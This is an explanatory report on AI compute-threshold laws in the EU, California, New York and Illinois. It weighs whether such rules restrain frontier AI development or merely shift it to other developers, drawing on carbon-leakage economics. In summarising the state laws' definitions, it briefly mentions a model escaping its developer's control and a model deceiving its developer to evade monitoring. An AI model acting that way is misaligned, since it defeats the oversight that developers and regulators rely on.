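# Do Compute Thresholds Deter AI Development? Regulation of Large Training Runs and the Developers Who Could Replace Those It Restrains

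## What compute thresholds are and what they require

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a legal rule applies to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that set theirs at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Developers above the threshold must publish certain documents, report serious accidents and, in the EU, test their models and reduce the dangers they find. Developers below it have far fewer obligations, often none. Lawmakers made this distinction to spare small companies, but it also means that work the rules discourage could move to developers the rules do not cover.

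### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a set structure. A training run finds good values for them. The computer feeds the model a stretch of data, usually text, compares the model's prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. For the largest models, this repeats for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

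Each adjustment to a model during training takes a great deal of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole run. It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 10,000 such chips for a year. It would take longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

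Regulators count FLOP mainly because the number is available early and roughly correlates with what they care about. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error in turn tends to mean greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that the count takes little effort and that an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. They also argue that because the cost of training rises in proportion to compute, a high threshold applies to developers who can afford to comply.

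Compute is a worse guide to a model's danger than to its capability, because capability is only weakly linked to danger. Some models trained with enormous compute are harmless, and some small ones may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm than for capability. They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would base the precautions a developer must take on evaluations of the model itself. There is a separate dispute over whether current thresholds identify the right models.

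### Estimating the compute of a run

For the type of model behind today's chatbots there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. N counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their parameters to process each token. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the model multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

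Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run lands just above the EU's threshold and at about an eighth of the states' threshold. To reach 10²⁶, the developer could enlarge both the model and the data by a factor of 2.9, to about 290 billion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. The developer chooses both numbers before the run begins, so it knows in advance, to a fair approximation, which thresholds the model will cross. Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that pace, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the gap between the two thresholds, in only about 20 months.

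The formula covers the main run only. Developers then train the model further, to make it follow instructions or reason at length, and people disagree about whether that compute should count. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In the cases they knew of in 2024, such fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run and at most about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. Many companies also repeat it on the same model, which would make the total hard to track. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. This seems to weaken the case for leaving it out, because a little extra compute can add a lot of capability. Lawmakers chose to include it. A recital of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and the three state laws count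 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications".

### From Executive Order 14110 to the state laws

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government if they were developing or planning to develop a model above that threshold, describe how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Heim and Koessler note that the order also set a threshold, in operations per second, for anyone who merely possessed a large enough computing cluster.

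President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order on frontier models sets up a voluntary government review of new models. According to an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq, the new order contains no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models it covers. State law still uses the compute figure from the rescinded order.

California was first, with Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York passed the first version of its law in December 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315.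 The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word.

All three state laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some light duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties as well.

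| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection. Large: safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including quarterly ones on internal use | AGORA |
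| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower clause. Large: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | New York State Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As New York, with whistleblower protection. Large: disclosure statement every year; yearly audit by an independent third party | Illinois General Assembly |

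The state duties depend on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

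The main requirement of the heavier tier is a safety framework, in which the developer describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it will do if so, how it guards unreleased models, and whether it brings in outside evaluators. The statutes prescribe these topics but leave the content to the company. Once the company publishes its framework, it is legally required to comply with it. The company can change the framework without official approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

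### Penalties, dates and reach

| State law | Maximum civil penalty | Start date | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No territorial clause |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York |
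| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | No general clause; the duty to file a statement covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in Illinois |

The start date for California comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's alert, reports that the amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to a tenth of those amounts. The maximum for a first violation is now 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

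The penalty clauses also have a gap. In all three states, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue, such as a young firm with rich investors and few customers, must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but those clauses set no fine if it fails to do so. In California, it can still be sued over its treatment of whistleblowers. The state laws therefore apply in full only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds.

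Lawyers differ somewhat on the laws' territorial reach. Morrison Foerster notes that California's law is not expressly limited to developers based in the state and so may apply to developers elsewhere. Latham & Watkins reads the Illinois law as covering any developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The analysis on Mondaq gives the broadest reading, under which all three laws bind any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That would include practically every major developer in the world. The definition of "deploy" partly supports this reading because it includes making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A foreign company that sells access in New York is therefore covered, while one that trains an equally capable model but serves only customers at home is not.

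Governments are also not covered, at least in New York and Illinois, where the statutes define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities and Empire AI, a research consortium.

Companies that build on someone else's model are a less obvious case. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On a natural reading, a firm that downloads a large model and uses a little compute to alter it does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used 10²⁶ operations itself. However, the rule for counting compute includes "the original training run" and does not specify whose run that must be.

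### Disclosure, testing and caps

Rules that attach to a compute threshold can ask for very different things, and their effect on a training run differs accordingly.

A disclosure duty obliges the developer to inform the public or an authority. The developer may still train a model of any size and choose when to release it. Compliance takes staff time and creates some legal and reputational risk, since a company that has publicly described its precautions is easier to embarrass or sue when it neglects them. The state laws consist mostly of disclosure duties. Even the transparency report is due only "before, or concurrently with" release, so a developer can publish the report and release the model on the same day. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Mondaq, which fits the view that large developers do not find such duties very burdensome.

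A testing or approval duty requires the developer to examine the model or let someone else examine it, and in stricter forms to wait for consent before release. This takes time, and a model can fail. The EU's requirements to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks are duties of this kind, although the developer does the work itself. Two requirements in the state laws come close but fall short. New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nothing about what the model can do. The Illinois audit goes deeper, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. But the audit is an annual check of whether the company has complied with the Act, and developers don't have to wait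 for the result before releasing a model.

A cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute, even if the developer agrees to disclosure and testing. None of the laws in the tables contains a cap, although some proposals for international agreements do. A developer in California may lawfully train a model with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations if it completes the required paperwork.

The existing laws could therefore reduce the amount of training only indirectly, if the cost, delay or publicity of compliance led a developer to cancel, shrink or postpone a run. They could also make a run safer without making it smaller. A cap would limit the size of the run directly. In each case, the immediate effect falls on the developers the rule covers, while other developers remain outside it. The California legislature acknowledged these other developers in the findings that open SB 53. It wanted to avoid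 "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, in which case the state may need further legislation. It is therefore uncertain whether total AI development would fall if the covered developers did less.

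## Three views on whether threshold rules restrain AI development

Two of the three views differ on what happens after a covered developer cancels or slows a training run. On the replacement view, other developers take up the work, so the rule mainly changes who does it. On the leader view, a few companies set the pace for everyone, so a rule that slows them slows the whole field. Holders of the third view, the wrong-trigger view, doubt that training compute identifies the dangerous developers in the first place.

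Much of the recent argument is about proposals from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In June 2026 it published a plan for a federal law under which outside experts would test the most advanced models and a government agency could block them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He meant that developers should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A second essay, on 30 November, set out what a law should contain. These proposals go well beyond the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois, and some of the fiercest objections are to them rather than to any law in force.

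### Other developers make up for restraint on the leaders

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto "czar", is the most prominent holder of the replacement view. By September 2026 he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. In August he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, for a new body that would test and approve models before release. He called the plan "FINRA for AI", after the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and said it would create "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take years over new products, and that "China's gonna win if we do this." The partisan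 website Freedom Bunker reproduces his remarks.

This follows only if approval slows American developers by enough to matter, and Chinese developers are both unwilling to slow down with them and able to carry on without them. Sacks is explicit that China is unwilling. He wrote in September that it is "very unlikely to join a global agreement", and he told CBS News that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. He says less about whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier by themselves. If they could, the US would lose its lead under a strict American rule, and companies outside the reach of American law would build equally capable models anyway, perhaps a little later.

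Sacks also makes a domestic version of the argument, about small companies. In October 2026 he posted an attack on a draft safety bill from Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him. On 30 November he argued that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. The proposed line of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ or so of the leading models. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a company a little over three years behind the leaders would already be at the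 line.

Anthropic's June plan would exempt small companies, because it would apply only to developers that cross 10²⁵ FLOP and also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Sacks's word "eventually" still has some force, because companies grow. He regards Anthropic's campaign as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. He made the same charge in October 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported it in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, but thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. Their sincerity wouldn't change the fact that a fixed cost weighs more on a small company.

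In Sacks's argument about China, American leaders do less and foreign developers replace them. In his argument about small companies, the American leaders instead replace small developers, who do less. Only the argument about China gives a reason to expect the frontier to keep advancing while the American leaders hold back.

Defenders of open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it, have their own reasons to oppose these rules. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which resembles the state laws but adds an emergency power to shut models down. One early analysis conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but condemned it because the regulator could later move the thresholds. An open developer caught by the new thresholds could not comply with a shutdown order, because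 it cannot switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favours stricter regulation, recounts this analysis in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter, and is not persuaded by it. He says that in practice the bill leaves open models alone and puts expensive requirements on the closed laboratories. On the replacement view, that difference is the problem, because it gives users and investors a reason to move to open models, including the Chinese ones that Mowshowitz considers the strongest.

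### The leaders are the developers that count

Very few companies can train a model at the frontier. In February 2025 Amodei listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, "perhaps Meta and xAI", and possibly the Chinese company DeepSeek, in ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. By September 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought two American companies dominated progress and China was too far behind for the West to lose its lead in a slowdown. Holders of the leader view think this concentration makes regulation feasible, because a government needs to find and restrain only a handful of companies.

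Heim and Koessler explain that compute is a good way to find them because it is easy to count and check, and hard to dodge. With a given model design and training method, a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable, and probably less dangerous, model. A company that shrinks a run to stay under the threshold therefore gives up part of what the rule was meant to control. Hiding a large run is also difficult. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in an AI newsletter, points out that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

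The Transformer essay also answers the worry about small companies. It suggests setting the threshold just above the compute used for the best existing models and testing every model that crosses it for dangerous capabilities. If the tests find none, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation. Only a few rich developers would ever have to comply. Without a threshold, regulators would have to test every new model, at a cost that many start-ups could not survive. Sacks also worries about start-ups, but the threshold he objects to is fixed and far below the frontier.

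Even a well-chosen threshold leaves developers below it unrestrained. That may matter less than it seems, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. They argue that slowing American companies alone "would also slow down China", because Chinese companies rely partly on American work. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

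The argument is that few companies can reach the frontier, that regulators can identify them, and that trailing developers advance partly by copying the leaders. If so, a rule that binds only the leaders also slows their followers. The argument doesn't depend on followers stopping, because a follower that improved more slowly would still reach each capability later than it otherwise would have.

Lifland and colleagues suggest four ways to slow American companies, and none depends on counting the FLOP in a training run:

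- The simplest is a temporary pause on improving capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally.
- A looser rule would make companies spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it for capability research.
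- A company could automate its own AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- The government could limit the risk a company may create, as judged by independent assessors.

They like the limit on risk best in principle, but think it would take longer to prepare and would do more damage if an incompetent or malicious government ran it. They describe all four proposals as tentative. They also want domestic rules to grow into an international agreement as early as possible, so they don't treat the effect on China as a substitute for one.

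### Training compute is the wrong trigger

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the case against compute thresholds in two essays in 2024. One of them, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, compares the thresholds with banking regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act treats American banks differently according to how much capital they hold. This creates some bad incentives, but companies seldom try to become smaller because they generally want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost, so AI companies want to get the same result with less of it whether or not they are regulated. Ball writes that thresholds "swim against the current of AI development", and they also give companies another reason to economise on compute.

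Almost everyone in the industry has such a reason. Start-ups and universities have little compute, and American export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips. The largest companies have plenty, but a small gain in efficiency can save them millions of dollars. Ball's examples include a Cohere model that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI combined existing open models into a better one without training anything from scratch. The price of compute also keeps falling.

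A regulator with a fixed threshold then has two bad choices, and under either one compute stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones. If it raises the threshold to keep up with the frontier, the rule covers only the largest companies, which in Ball's view already take safety seriously and test their models. Smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute than the threshold. If it leaves the threshold where it is, cheaper compute gradually brings more of the industry under oversight. In the spring of 2024 Ball thought this was unjustified, given how little harm advanced AI had done.

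His second essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, adds two ways technical change could weaken the count. OpenAI's o1 models improved when they spent more time reasoning about a question, so part of their capability came from compute used after training. Ball thought o1 would probably have escaped California's Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at the next generation of models and had recently been vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. Developers were also learning to split one training run among several data centres. Some proposals would have required data centres to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a large model. A developer could avoid those checks by renting a smaller amount at each of several sites.

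Splitting a run across data centres doesn't change its total compute, however. A developer that used four data centres to perform 10²⁶ operations would still be subject to the state laws, though the authorities would be less likely to notice. Ball was unsure how far the technique would go, and he didn't expect the leading American companies to use it to hide their runs. The Transformer essay replies that regulators could also count the compute used for reasoning, or cover any model as capable as those above the line, though it admits that this is "a bit of a fudge".

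Ball's conclusion is about what should trigger regulation, and he accepts some uses of compute figures. He calls the threshold in Executive Order 14110 "a plausible first draft", good enough for getting about four large companies to tell the government their plans. For anything more lasting or costly, he would rather amend existing law, speed up voluntary technical standards and develop good practice for testing.

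Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a milder position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom had requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and take no side on any particular bill. They argue that lawmakers should first decide what a rule is for and then choose a measure to suit it, which might be a model's number of users rather than its training FLOP. They also say that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold value, because the technology changes quickly. Senate Bill 53 became law three months after the report, with the same 10²⁶ figure that Ball had criticised.

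### How the views combine

Heim and Koessler describe much the same dilemma as Ball. They write that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, because developers need less compute for a given capability, while cheaper compute is a reason to raise it, because the rule would otherwise cover more and more small developers. Ball concludes that governments should stop using compute to trigger regulation of models. Heim and Koessler would keep it as a first filter, update it and add other measures. The disagreement depends partly on how fast training methods improve. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, but they assume a given training method. That assumption is reasonable if methods improve gradually, and much less so if they improve as fast as Ball expects.

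One can therefore believe that the leaders matter most but that compute is a poor way to regulate them. Amodei has moved in this direction. Anthropic's June plan starts with compute and company size but would later switch to model capabilities, since the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. In his November essay, he preferred capability thresholds to compute caps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* both report that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that regulators could block the training or use of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much they would restrain anyone.

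Sacks accepts a central premise of the leader view. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay, Sacks told them both to slow down without waiting for Washington. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He added that liability for damage and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already gave them good reasons to slow down. This fits awkwardly with his warning to CBS News a day later that China would race ahead. If two American companies are the frontier, slowing down gives others time to catch up, but it doesn't follow that the others can go further. Perhaps Sacks would say that two companies can speed up again when a rival gets close, while a pause by everyone, or a permanent licensing agency, is harder to undo.

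Ball's objections also partly support the replacement view. He warns that attempts to control AI could end like the War on Drugs, driving much of AI development "into the dark". And if efficiency gains let developers reach dangerous capabilities below the threshold, they also make it easier for a small or foreign developer to replace a leading one.

Amodei said in February 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls quickly, so several companies will soon produce models of that quality cheaply. At the same time, the leaders and some of their rivals spend much more to train better ones. The replacement view is therefore most plausible for capabilities that some model already has, and the leader view for capabilities that no model has yet. A rule could delay the first model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, yet have little effect on how quickly other developers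 copied it. The Transformer essay similarly defends thresholds only for spotting a dangerous capability when it first appears, and does not address what to do once smaller models have it too.

### The factual questions that divide them

Follower dependence, the share of a leader's delay that passes on to the developers behind it, probably matters most. If a rule delays the leaders by a year and their followers by six months, the dependence is one half. Sacks's argument about China requires low dependence, while the argument of Lifland and colleagues requires fairly high dependence. The better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation that Amodei wants would slow followers directly. But it would also make them develop more on their own instead of copying the leaders, so a later slowdown by the leaders would affect them less.

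A follower with good ideas of its own still needs chips, so it also matters who else has the computing power for a large run. The replacement view holds only if outside developers own enough or can rent it. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and, in the November essay, to limit its remote access to data centres elsewhere. Ball's argument at least partly weakens the case for these limits, because he expects developers who are short of compute to learn to manage with less, and universities and start-ups to pool what they have. That might let them reproduce last year's capabilities but not replace a leader at the frontier.

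Estimates of how long a rule would delay developers vary enormously, mainly because people have different rules in mind. Sacks's estimate of years refers to approval before release. Amodei's November essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Disclosure is a lighter burden still, and Anthropic joined OpenAI in endorsing the Illinois bill, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026. If large developers do find such duties light, the replacement view hardly applies in Illinois, because a law that barely slows the leaders leaves no gap for others to fill. Holders of the leader view could also expect little benefit from such a law, unless the published plans and audits lead companies to train their models more safely.

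Lastly, governments may be able to extend the rules to developers they don't yet cover. Lifland and colleagues would begin with American companies and widen the arrangement later, and Amodei's September plan ends with an attempt at global coordination. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Sacks expects China to refuse, and the early signs from Beijing were poor. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Within the US, Congress could extend a rule to smaller developers whenever it chose. That would leave fewer developers free to replace the leaders, but it would also impose the rule's costs on the small companies that Sacks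 says he wants to protect.

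## The economics of replacement: when others make up for a restricted developer

Economists studied replacement in climate policy long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. When a group of countries burns or extracts less fossil fuel, the world price changes and countries outside the group burn or extract more. The leakage rate is the increase outside the group divided by the reduction inside it. At a rate of 25%, a reduction of 100 tonnes inside the group leads to 25 extra tonnes outside it.

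The same calculation applies to AI training, within limits, and it reduces much of the dispute between the replacement view and the leader view to a few quantities. The AI figures in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates.

### Marginal and inframarginal developers

A marginal supplier is the one whose output changes first when demand or price changes a little. Saying that a leading AI company is "not the marginal supplier" could mean either that the company earns so much from its models that the rule won't stop it from training them, or that it would train less but other developers would train more, so the total would hardly change. Both claims imply that the rule has little effect on total training. But a heavier burden might stop the company in the first case, while in the second it would mostly shift more training to other developers.

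Let V be the profit a developer expects from a training run before compliance costs, and K the cost of compliance, including staff time, delay and legal risk. The developer goes ahead if V is greater than K, so the rule eliminates only the runs for which V lies between zero and K. If K is $20 million, a company that expects a profit of $2 billion still trains its model and earns 1% less, while a company that expects $10 million cancels. Economists call the first company inframarginal because it is well inside the range where production is profitable. The rule reduces that company's profit and may also affect how carefully it trains, but it doesn't change the number of runs.

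The oil industry has the same division. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, examined whether Norway should extract less oil to reduce world emissions. They point out that moderate price changes affect when producers extract cheap oil, but not whether they do. Price changes can determine whether producers extract marginal resources, such as fields in very deep water, small fields and projects that get more oil out of ageing ones. One Norwegian field, Ivar Aasen, needed a price of about $60 a barrel to break even, while oil sold for an average of $84.50 in 2009–2011. At that average price, the field could have paid a production tax of $14 a barrel and still made money, but not the $50 tax recommended in the paper's main calculation.

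The state disclosure duties, like the $14 tax, are probably too small a burden to change the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the Illinois bill. Replacement becomes a concern only when a rule is burdensome enough to change the leading developers' plans.

### The leakage rate

Training can be treated as a good whose price is the revenue a developer can expect per unit of training. If a rule makes covered developers train less, they compete less and this price rises. Outside developers then train more, and some customers buy less. The price stops rising when the increase in outside training and the drop in purchases together equal the original cut.

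Three quantities determine how the responses divide:

- u is the outside developers' share of all training before the rule.
- s is their elasticity of supply, the percentage by which they expand when the price rises by 1%.
- e is the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

Let Q be total training and r the proportional rise in price. Outside developers start with uQ and expand by s × r × uQ. Customers cut back by e × r × Q. The leakage rate L is the outside expansion as a share of the two responses together:

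L = suQr / (suQr + eQr) = su / (su + e)

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, derives the same result for countries that leave fossil fuel in the ground, using the slopes of the supply and demand curves instead of elasticities. His demand term includes only the countries outside the agreement, because the participants set their own consumption separately. A compute threshold restricts training but not purchases, so e here covers customers everywhere.

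| Illustrative case | u | s | e | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders, short of chips | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% |
| More outsiders, still short of chips | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 17% |
| Few outsiders, able to expand easily | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 23% |
| More outsiders, able to expand easily, and customers who buy almost regardless of price | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 71% |

In the first row, su is 0.05, so the leakage rate is 0.05 divided by 1.05, or about 5%. For every 100 units of training that the covered developers give up, total training worldwide falls by 95. In the last row, su is 1.2 and the rate is 1.2 divided by 1.7, or about 71%, so total training falls by 29. People who hold the replacement view probably have something like the last row in mind, and those who hold the leader view probably have something like the first.

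A small outside share doesn't guarantee low leakage. The third row has the same small group of outsiders as the first, but leakage is almost five times higher because they can expand more easily. Leakage therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can get chips, electricity and engineers, and how soon. The elasticity of supply tends to be higher over several years than over several months because companies need time to build data centres, so a rule that looks effective in its first year could look much less so by its fifth.

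The formula also applies only to small cuts. Outside developers may find it easy to expand by the first 10% but impossible to expand by the next 50%, or they may need a large gap in the market before it is worth building anything.

### Leakage estimates for coal and oil

According to Harstad, most estimates of carbon leakage lie between 5% and 25%, but the rate can be higher if few countries take part, the policy is ambitious and the period is long. He cites an estimate that leakage from the countries in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rose from 22% to 28% when the United States dropped out. Leakage rose because u was larger. Another study, which looked at the long term and let firms enter and leave the market, found leakage of up to 130%. The formula above can't give a figure over 100%, because in it outsiders respond only to the price, but leakage can exceed that limit if whole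 firms can close in one country and open in another.

Those numbers are rather optimistic for compute thresholds. As Harstad notes, most of the literature deals with policies that reduce fuel use. Restricting training is more like restricting extraction, for which Fæhn and colleagues found much higher leakage. They set the elasticities of oil demand and of supply from outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, at 0.5 each. When Norway extracted one barrel less, other producers made up about 51% of it if OPEC behaved competitively, and 55% if OPEC used its market power to maximise its income. Some oil users also switched to coal and gas. Overall, for each tonne of emissions avoided by leaving Norwegian oil in the ground, world emissions fell by only 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes.

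The simple formula comes close to their result. Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil, so u is 0.98, and with s and e both at 0.5, L is just under 50%. A small supplier acting alone faces high leakage because almost everyone else is an outsider. This bears on Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without waiting for a law. Suppose a law that binds all the leading American companies leaves 10% of training outside, while a voluntary slowdown by two of them leaves 70% outside. With s at 0.5 and e at 1, leakage would be 5% under the law and 26% under the voluntary slowdown.

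The results changed greatly when Fæhn and colleagues varied their assumptions. The net reduction was 0.53 tonnes if demand was twice as elastic as supply, and 0.20 tonnes if supply was twice as elastic as demand. It fell to 0.005 tonnes if OPEC chose to keep the price of oil fixed, because OPEC would then be the marginal supplier, filling any gap at the old price. The replacement view would be right about AI if some outside developer or government had both the spare computing power and the will to fill the gap left by restricted developers.

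Despite high leakage, the published version of the study, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2017), still recommends that about two-thirds of Norway's contribution to lower global emissions come from extracting less oil, because closing the least profitable fields costs little. Leakage reduces what a cut achieves, but the cut is still worthwhile if the remaining reduction justifies its cost. Sacks's argument about China therefore has to show both that leakage is high and that what the US would lose, in its lead or in business, outweighs the benefit of whatever reduction remains.

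Harstad proposes that the participating countries buy the foreign deposits that are only just worth exploiting and leave them unused. The owners would sell cheaply because those deposits would earn them little. With those deposits off the market, a slightly higher price would bring out no extra foreign supply, so the participants could cut their own extraction without leakage. Fæhn and colleagues call this result promising but list practical obstacles, such as incomplete contracts and buyers who know less than sellers.

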